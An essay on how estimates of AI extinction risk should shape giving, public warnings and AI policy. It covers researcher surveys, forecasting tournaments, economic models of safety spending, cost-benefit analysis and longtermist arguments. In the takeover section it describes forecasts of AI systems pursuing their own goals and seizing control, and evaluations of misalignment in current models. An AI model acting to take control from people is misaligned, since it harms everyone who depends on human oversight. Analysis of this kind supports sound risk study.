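# How a view on AI extinction risk should change priorities across cause areas

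## The three decisions and the estimates of risk they start from

Extinction risk from AI is the probability that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans, either by a stated date or given a stated event. People who build and study the same systems put it anywhere from almost zero to almost one. Three kinds of decision depend on this probability. Donors and people choosing a career have to decide how much effort to move to AI from other cause areas, broad problems such as global health, farmed animal welfare or pandemics. Researchers, officials and company staff who think the danger is real have to decide whether and how to tell the public. Governments and AI companies have to decide whether to support AI progress or slow it.

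All three decisions were publicly debated in 2026. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on social media that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him as a sign that P(doom), shorthand for "probability of doom", has gone mainstream, and doubts that inventing such numbers helps anyone. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Pacing means slowing the improvement of the most capable systems, without necessarily stopping it. The signatories requested the ability to slow down, which is weaker than requesting a slowdown. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound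 alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers went further and favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Much of the public argument conflates extinction with existential catastrophe. Extinction means that everyone dies. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as an irreversible loss of control to AI that leaves survivors. An estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe should therefore be at least as high as one for extinction.

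### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A common way to compare cause areas starts from expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A project with a one in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives, the same as a project certain to save 1,000. A donor needs to know the marginal effect, which is what the next unit of money or work achieves. This depends only partly on the size of the whole problem.

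Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, usually split the marginal effect into importance, tractability and neglectedness:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem removed) × (% of the problem removed per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

Importance is the first bracket, tractability the middle one and neglectedness the last. The intermediate units cancel, which leaves good per dollar.

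A donation can save more lives by going to a smaller problem if much less money already goes to that problem. In an invented example, problem A will kill 1,000,000 people unless someone prevents it, and $1 billion already goes towards preventing it. Problem B will kill 100,000 and gets $50 million. If each 1% increase in resources removes 0.1% of either problem, a donor with $10 million can raise A's funding by 1%, which saves 1,000 lives, or raise B's funding by 20%, which removes 2% of the problem and saves 2,000 lives.

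Now let new evidence double the expected deaths from A. The donor's $10 million would then save 2,000 lives in either place, and the choice is a tie. Changing one's mind about the probability of extinction works like this: it multiplies the importance of AI work and leaves the other two factors where they were. (The example also assumes that every extra percent of resources works as well as the last. That is tolerable for one donor and much less so for a government that means to multiply a budget by ten.)

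### What the estimates measure

In the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. They used three wordings, each with different respondents. One asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", another added a limit of 100 years, and the third asked about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the median was 5% or 10% depending on the wording.

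The 10% came from the wording about loss of control, even though extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, which includes it. Different people answered each wording, and many presumably gave round numbers, so the gap between 5% and 10% deserves little weight. For the undated wording, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents, so a minority with high answers raised the mean to about three times the median. All three wordings include disempowerment, so none of them gives a figure for extinction alone.

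*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports the same 5% median from a 2016 survey, for an outcome described as "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median was still 5% in 2023 despite large changes in AI, which suggests that the answers reflect general unease more than any particular evidence.

Forecasting exercises define the event more precisely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting world events. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports median estimates of 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. For AI-caused extinction by the same date, Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* lists 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.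 The catastrophe estimates are four to six times as high, so quoting one as an extinction estimate overstates the extinction risk by about that factor.

The institute's newer work is a recurring panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between May and June 2026 it asked them about the same kind of catastrophe under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

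| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

When no scenario was specified, the experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Giving the rapid scenario a weight of one in four and the slow one the rest produces roughly the same figures, although medians do not strictly average like that and progress could also fall somewhere in between. A reader who thinks rapid progress is much more likely than one in four should therefore use a number closer to the lower row, even if they trust these experts on everything else.

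This affects how far to trust the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they and the domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. On AI, the superforecasters did worse. They had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while experts had given 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the 18 months up to October 2026 and also found that both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, superforecasters by more. Underestimating the speed of AI is a different mistake from underestimating its danger, since a forecaster could come to expect faster progress and still think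 that killing every human is very hard. But the panel's own risk estimates rise steeply when progress is fast, so underestimating speed probably lowered the superforecasters' risk figures somewhat.

The most extreme estimates come from individuals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 20% for Yoshua Bengio and 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of neural networks, and warns that "doom" may mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, another pioneer, and matches it to a scenario in which people do not build unfriendly AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people with opposing views discuss their reasons at length, and they still disagreed widely. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an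 AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

Each side can point to a reason to doubt the other's estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so some of the low estimates may come from people who have never heard the argument for the risk. People who spend their time on AI risk, meanwhile, often do so because they were already worried. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject had a mean estimate of 50.5% before anyone had spoken, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes partly to self-selection. Neither reason shows who is right, but both make it unwise to treat an average of everyone's estimates as a consensus.

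### Takeover, and the models that exist today

The most discussed estimate of late 2026 is of the risk of AI takeover, rather than of extinction or mass death as such. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead the US government's AI Safety Institute, began a series of lectures in Toronto in November by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the true risk is lower, because he hopes governments will slow development down. In an interview with Patel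 (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk for the coming year alone looks more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers move as fast as they can without precautions that would slow them down.

Christiano finds it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, and he calls takeover terrible even if they survive. Comparing his estimate of takeover risk with an estimate of extinction risk therefore requires a conversion. If, for illustration, one takeover in four killed everyone, a 10% risk of takeover would include a 2.5% risk of extinction. The other 7.5% would still count as existential catastrophe if humanity never regained control.

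His warning is about systems that don't exist yet. He gives about a one in three chance that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, arrives within a year if development does not slow. The evidence points to low risk for existing models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) was unlikely as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

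If a model is safe because it is too weak to do great harm, that assurance will not hold as models get stronger, so the low figure for July 2026 is little guide to the risk from models a lab will train in 2027. The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In November, METR published a second review with much more access to private data, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. These findings do not conflict with Christiano's view, because today's models could be safe to sell even if training their successors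 at full speed is reckless.

### When a risk is substantial

People on all sides describe the risk as "substantial" or "negligible", and the words mean little without a date, a condition and a comparison.

A 10% risk can imply annual risks that differ by a factor of a hundred, depending on the period it covers. Spread evenly over a century, it is about 0.1% a year. Over a decade, as in Hubinger's estimate, it is about 1% a year. Christiano's 10%, which is for takeover, falls within a single year. A donor who waits five years for better evidence loses little of the chance to reduce a risk spread over a century, but could lose all of it if the risk is concentrated in one year, because that year may come before the donor acts.

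The conditions attached to an estimate matter most for the decision about speed. An unconditional estimate already includes a guess about what governments and companies will do. If Christiano lowers his estimate because he expects governments to slow AI progress, a government cannot then cite the lower number as a reason not to slow it. The government needs two estimates, one of the risk if it slows progress and one of the risk if it doesn't. The expert panel's slow and rapid scenarios come closer to this, but a world where progress happens to be slow may differ in other ways from one where a government has slowed it.

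A 1% chance of rain is small enough to ignore, but in a world of about eight billion people, a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". He is clearly comparing it with the risks people accept from other technologies.

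AI risk can also be compared with other threats to humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord put existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, as tabulated in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). His figure for AI is about one in ten. If the AI risk were 1% instead, it would still be ten times his figure for nuclear war, but at LeCun's 0.01% it would be a tenth of that figure. In the 2026 panel, the median expert attributes about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

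### Size, leverage and cost

Even a well-specified estimate of extinction risk is not enough to decide what to do, because the decision also depends on how much an action would reduce the risk. A 1% risk that a programme could cut to 0.8% is a better target than a 10% risk that the best available programme, at the same price, could cut only to 9.9%, because the reduction is twice as large in absolute terms. Similarly, someone who expects a 50% chance of AI takeover at full speed and 45% with a slowdown would gain less from slowing AI (five percentage points) than someone whose figures are 10% and 2% (eight points).

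In Jones's economic model, the amount a society should spend on reducing a risk depends on three separate factors: the size of the risk, how strongly it responds to spending, and the value of the lives at stake compared with the consumption people give up. Jones multiplies the three, so if spending has no effect, the right amount is zero, however large the risk. The scenarios in which Jones finds no case for spending are essentially those that combine a low risk with an ineffective way of reducing it.

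The three decisions differ more in their downsides than in the risk they respond to. Money moved to AI safety can no longer fund malaria control or work on factory farming. A public warning is easy to issue, but it can reduce the speaker's credibility and draw attention from other harms. Slowing AI delays any cures and economic growth it would have brought, and may put rivals ahead if they don't slow down too. A person can therefore accept Hubinger's 10% estimate, give up a career in global health because of it, and still oppose a slowdown.

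## How much spending the risk justifies if only people now alive count

Many arguments for preventing extinction rest on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. A simpler argument takes a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. This version counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive, who would lose the rest of their lives in an extinction. It assumes that preventing one expected death is worth about $10 million, that AI carries an extinction risk of around 1% or more, and that spending can lower that risk. If all three assumptions hold, a society that spends almost nothing on the problem spends too little.

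The $10 million is the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it from what people pay to reduce their risk of death slightly, or what they are paid to accept slightly more risk, such as the extra wages for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use this figure to decide whether regulations, such as road safety rules, are worth their cost.

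At the same price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output per person. This is an upper limit because it assumes the money removes the risk completely.

### Jones's model

Jones built a model to find the right amount when money removes only part of the risk. A representative person, who stands in for the whole population, has an income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. After a first period of about ten years comes a single chance of extinction, δ(x), which is smaller the more society has spent. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a value V. The person chooses x to maximise

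u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c now, and β discounts the future by about 1% a year.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good in either use. A dollar less of consumption costs u′(c) in satisfaction. A dollar more of safety lowers the risk by −δ′(x), and avoiding extinction is worth βV. Setting u′(c) equal to −δ′(x) × βV and rearranging gives

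s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, so the left side is safety spending divided by consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180.

As a rough example, Jones assumes a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size. Society should then spend about 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. If the risk were 0.1% and the other two factors stayed the same, it should spend about 0.18% of GDP.

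Effectiveness should depend on how much society already spends, so Jones then models it as a function of spending. In the baseline, half of the 1% risk remains however much is spent, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This amount is higher than in the rough case entirely because effectiveness is 0.275 at that point instead of 0.01.

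| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| A life worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |

Halving the risk has the same effect on the right amount to spend as halving the value of a life, because the two affect that amount only through their product. More effective spending can lower the right amount, since less money then achieves most of the possible reduction in risk.

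Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk evenly from between 0% and 2% and most of the other inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Even with every other input at its baseline, society should spend nothing if the risk is 0.1%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly, so on Jones's baseline assumptions they should oppose any spending.

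The 65% depends on input ranges that Jones chose because evidence is lacking, so it shouldn't be read as the probability that large spending is right. The 8.1% is an average of the amounts that would be best if society knew the true inputs in each run. A government has to pick one amount without knowing them, and the best single amount may differ from that average.

### The double-digit figures look too high

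Jones's larger results fail a simple check, because the spending would cost more than the risk reduction is worth. In the baseline, money can remove at most half a percentage point of risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing that full half point would be worth 0.5% × $10 million = $50,000 per person, or $5,000 a year for ten years, about 6% of GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP would cost each person around $13,000 a year and still leave a third of the removable risk.

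The discrepancy seems to come from the units. Income and spending in the model are totals for a ten-year period, but Jones measures the value of a life in single years of consumption. A life is worth about 180 years of consumption, or about 18 ten-year periods. Using 18 instead of 180 in the formula lowers the rough case from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year and the baseline to zero. The zero can be confirmed without the model. Spending a whole year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 per person at $10 million a life.

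This doesn't refute the argument, but it makes the argument depend more on how much the spending would reduce the risk. Jones's most cautious recommendation is at least 1% of GDP a year, which Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion. Over a decade that is about $3.1 trillion. At $10 million for each of 340 million American lives, the spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points (somewhat more after discounting). To justify the spending, someone who puts the risk at 1% has to believe that the programme would remove about a tenth of it, while someone who puts it at 10% has to believe that it would remove only about a hundredth.

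### What the money would buy

There are no data on how much a given amount of spending lowers the risk of extinction from AI. In the slides for *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks over the 0.01 in the model. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a different model and calls the underinvestment in AI safety "colossal", but it avoids the same difficulty by assuming that safety is certain if society pays a share of its consumption every year.

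Jones also leaves open what the money would pay for, as DT Next's *Future-proofing* points out. In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known method is to slow AI improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. That ignores research on aligning AI systems with human intentions and on how they work internally, although nobody has measured how much extinction risk such research removes. Lashkari has a related worry that Jones treats safety spending as separate from the speed of AI development, while most of the proposals Lashkari looks at would affect development too. If the effective measures mostly slow AI, their main cost is lost growth, which Jones studied separately in 2024 and which a safety budget will not include.

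Jones's baseline may also underestimate what small budgets can achieve. On his curve, the first billion dollars lowers the risk hardly more than the hundredth does. But worldwide spending on the problem was only a little over $100 million in 2024, by the estimate DT Next cites, and a field that small can presumably put new money into its most promising unfunded work. A US programme of $10 billion over a decade would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by three in a million. Even if the risk is only 0.05% a decade, that is less than 1% of it. Someone could therefore accept the superforecasters' low estimate, reject Jones's percentages of GDP, and still want the budget to grow many times over.

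Two more of Lashkari's points have opposite implications for spending. The person in Jones's model chooses once, whereas a real government learns about the danger over time. This can favour spending less now and adjusting later, if the warning comes early enough. Jones also treats the probability of extinction as known. A government that distrusts every estimate might plan for the worst one it finds plausible, and would then spend more.

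### Covid, asteroids and everyone dying at once

Jones argues for taking such sums seriously by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so a comparable sacrifice might seem reasonable. Jones says the analogy has many limits, including that the pandemic was relatively short and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

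The analogy is also weak in other ways. Lashkari notes that Covid was clearly killing individual people and that the costs of responding were well defined. Judith Chevalier, an economist who commented on the paper, adds in *Existential AI risk* (2025) that people who stayed at home protected themselves, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. If AI could kill everyone, a country that pays for safety protects all the others equally, so each has a reason to let someone else pay.

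Chevalier suggests asteroid defence as a closer parallel, since a large asteroid could also kill everyone and deflecting it would protect every country. She estimates that about $3 billion of US spending halved the danger, lowering the chance that an asteroid devastates the country by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. That is about $750,000 per expected American life saved. Jones's corresponding figure is $7.5 million, which allows for the people he considers being ten years older when the danger comes. With a value as low as Chevalier's, the best amount to spend in Jones's baseline would be zero, even in his own units.

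Chevalier's estimate is probably too low, because it counts an asteroid big enough to destroy a city as if it would kill the whole US population. Counting only asteroids that could end civilisation raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still far below the official price. But low spending in the past is weak evidence about what society ought to spend. In a 2023 survey Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or may find very small probabilities hard to judge. If the second explanation is right, asteroid spending is a mistake rather than a guide to what society should spend. Chevalier herself thinks society should invest significantly more against AI risk.

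Both commentators question whether the harm of extinction equals the sum of individual deaths. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000, made by people who expect the world to carry on if they die. Nobody has observed what people would pay to avoid a 1% chance that their children, friends and country all vanish with them. They might pay more than 100 times what they pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, because they would lose everything they hoped to leave behind. They might also pay less, because such a large payment would mean giving up things they need. Jones's model allows for the second effect, since each remaining dollar of consumption becomes more valuable as spending to reduce the risk rises. Adding up the deaths is at least a natural starting point for someone who counts only harm to people now alive, but it is much more contestable for someone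 who thinks the end of humanity is a further loss, because the sum leaves that loss out.

### Cost-benefit analysis as public policy

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use an approach that doesn't require a model of the whole economy. They estimate that a set of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these measures would lower by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people.

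Because the world population is below nine billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least five ninths of the reduction in catastrophe risk, which saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the discounted benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the measures pass the cost-benefit test even if nobody else counts.

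Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to be unfavourable to their case. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. The size of the reduction is still a judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that all fit the present evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. If only living Americans count and the other cautious inputs stay, the measures break even at a reduction of about 0.08 points, which leaves little room for error. If some measures reduce risk more per dollar than others, the least cost-effective may fail the test even though the set as a whole passes.

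Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance and most of the rest is for defences against pandemics. Jones's 1% of GDP would come to about $3 trillion over the same decade, or about 300 times that AI budget. All three believe the United States underspends, but the case for $10 billion is far stronger than the case for $3 trillion because it rests on much weaker assumptions about how effective the spending would be.

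Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis should set the catastrophe policy of democratic governments. US agencies already have to use it for major regulations. It rests largely on what citizens would pay to protect themselves, so it seldom demands much more than their own interests support. They contrast this with policy based on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss might have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not keep it in office. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to the cost-benefit standard in politics. Longtermists could still persuade citizens to pay more out of moral conviction. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65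 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild.

Longtermists can object that this falls well short of what they want. Shulman and Thornley reply that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective measures pass the ordinary test anyway and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. In their illustration, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

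That reply works better for pandemics than for AI. Shulman and Thornley consider some policies too burdensome for the present generation, including paying researchers to stop work on dangerous technologies and regulating new technology very cautiously. If slowing AI is the most effective way to make it safe, a cost-benefit policy could miss much of the available reduction in risk. "Almost as much" also refers to percentage points of risk, and anyone who gives great weight to future people can value the last few tenths of a point more than everything else in the budget.

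Under the ordinary test, smaller and poorer countries also have much less reason to act. A country with a fifth of the US population that values each life at a fifth as much would gain about $26 billion from the same $400 billion of measures, so it should contribute to a shared programme but not pay for one alone. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries split the cost, which would justify more spending than any of them would undertake separately.

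### Why the result does not settle where a donor should give

A government might pay $7 million or $10 million to save a life, but a private donor can save lives abroad for a few thousand dollars each, so AI safety has to be far more cost-effective to justify a donation than to justify government spending. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022) roughly estimates the cost per life saved, counting only people now alive, and finds existential risk work about as cost-effective as the best near-term alternatives. On these estimates, a strong preference for existential risk work requires either some concern for future people or optimistic assumptions about tractability.

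A comment under Lifland's post estimates that a programme that lowers existential risk by one percentage point would pass a US government test if it cost less than $16.5 trillion. To save lives more cheaply than the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help the world's poorest people, it would have to cost less than $234 billion. The government standard is therefore about 70 times as lenient. Shulman and Thornley's measures, at $400 billion for a tenth of a point, cost $4 trillion per point, which passes the government test but is about 17 times too expensive to meet the GiveWell standard.

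In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis estimated what it would cost a donor to save a year of life by reducing extinction risk. If everyone died tomorrow, the 7.6 billion people then alive would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years of life. Lewis assumed that the risk of extinction from all causes was 1% over the century, and that $1 billion would remove about 1% of one year's share of that risk. His average cost was $9,200 per year of life saved, which he considered good value compared with health spending in rich countries but worse than the best global health work.

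Averaging the possible costs per year of life gives too much weight to the cases where the money achieves little. Lewis expected the $1 billion to save about 330,000 years of life, or roughly $3,000 per year. This is the better figure for a donor who wants to save as many years as possible in expectation. For comparison, a $3,000 donation that saves a child who lives another 50 years costs $60 per year of life.

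If only people now alive count, the size of the risk can determine whether AI safety or malaria prevention is the better buy. Suppose $1 billion still removes 1% of a year's risk. At Jones's rate of 1% a decade, which is ten times Lewis's, saving a year of life through AI safety costs about $300, and malaria prevention remains the better buy. At Hubinger's 10% a decade, the cost falls to about $30, which makes AI safety the better buy. A danger 50 years away justifies less spending, because many people now alive will have died of other causes by then and the rest will have fewer years to lose.

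But a donor adds to whatever others already give, and the best opportunities get funded first. The same commenter under Lifland's post guesses that the first percentage point of reduction in existential risk might cost $10 billion and the next more than $100 billion. At $10 billion a point, existential risk work would save over 20 times as many lives per dollar as GiveWell's charities. At $100 billion, it would save only about twice as many, a difference well within the error of any of these estimates.

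## What changes if future generations count

If only people now alive count, a war that kills 99% of humanity is 99% as bad as one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this misses most of what is bad about extinction. As Pierson and Gibert recount in the podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad*, he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He judged the difference between the two wars to be far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Parfit's judgement depends on an impersonal view, on which the welfare of people who might come to exist also counts.

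### Astronomical waste and strong longtermism

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how much the future could hold. The local supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them costs more than ten trillion potential lives, a loss he called astronomical waste. This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed:

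1. The lives that an advanced civilisation could create would be worth living.
2. Value adds up across people, and a life counts for as much whenever it happens.
3. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades loses a tiny share of what they could support.
4. Extinction loses all of it.
5. So a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than any speed-up that people could realistically achieve.

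Bostrom judged that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worth it if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. He thought the conclusion would still hold with some discounting of the future. Someone who counts only people now alive can't use the argument, because everyone now alive would be dead long before a 10-million-year delay ended.

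Greaves and MacAskill defend a more general claim in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Strong longtermism holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They argue that the future is vast in expectation (over 200,000 more years if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species) and that all consequences matter equally, whenever they occur. They answer the objection that nobody can predictably affect events so far away by pointing to attractor states, which tend to persist once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, and a permanent political order might be another.

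The economist Philip Trammell gives a compact version for donors in a discussion that Mathers (2025) opened with *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. Suppose the best charity for the near term does one unit of near-term good, and a donation to asteroid monitoring does more than two units of long-term good. The best option overall must then do more than two units of good. At most one of those units can be near-term, so most of the good must be long-term. The proof is valid whether or not asteroid monitoring is the best option. The second premise is its weak point, because asteroid monitoring may already have the money it needs, and if AI is likely to kill everyone within decades, spotting an asteroid that would hit in 300 years does little good.

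### When a higher risk does not make prevention more valuable

In his calculation, Bostrom assumes that humanity will last the full billion years if it survives this catastrophe. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad works out what follows if every later century is as dangerous as this one.

His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, gives each century of human existence the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. If people get through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

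v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through rises by f × r, so the gain is

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The risk r cancels out of the gain from prevention, because a higher risk makes prevention more likely to save the future but also makes that future shorter. If r is 20% and f is 10%, the chance of survival rises by two percentage points, survival is worth 5v, and the gain is 0.1v. If r is only 2%, the same 10% cut raises the chance of survival by 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v.

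This conflicts with the rule that doubling the risk doubles the importance of reducing it. The rule still holds for people alive this century, whose gain is f × r × v. They get a fifth of the total gain when the risk is 20% and a fiftieth when it is 2%. The rest goes to later generations, whose gain shrinks as the risk grows.

Pessimism further weakens the case for reducing risk if an action removes a fixed number of percentage points. A two-point cut gains 0.1v when the risk is 20% and 1v when it is 2%. Thorstad also models later centuries as more valuable, for instance because more people live in them. If value grows in proportion to time, a 10% cut gains 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 50v at a risk of 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut gains 4.5v and about 50,000v respectively, so growth adds more to the value of the cut when the risk is low. Cutting the risk by 10%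 in every future century gains only five ninths of v if the risk is 20%.

A tenth of v is still a lot. Suppose v is ten billion lives and a $400 billion programme lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At a constant risk of 20% a century, the programme saves 50 million lives in expectation, or one for every $8,000. Bed nets save a life from malaria for about $5,000, by the estimate Thorstad uses. On these assumptions, counting future generations makes AI safety competitive with the best global health work, though much less valuable than Bostrom and the longtermists claim.

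### Whether the danger will pass

The result is very different if the high risk is temporary. Under the time of perils hypothesis, extinction risk is high now and will become very low if humanity survives this period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after it. Getting through this century is then worth 1,000v, so the same two-point cut gains 20v, 200 times as much as before, and the imaginary programme would save a life for $40.

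The table gives the gain from a 10% cut in this century's risk, using Thorstad's formula, if the risk stays at 20% until the perils end:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
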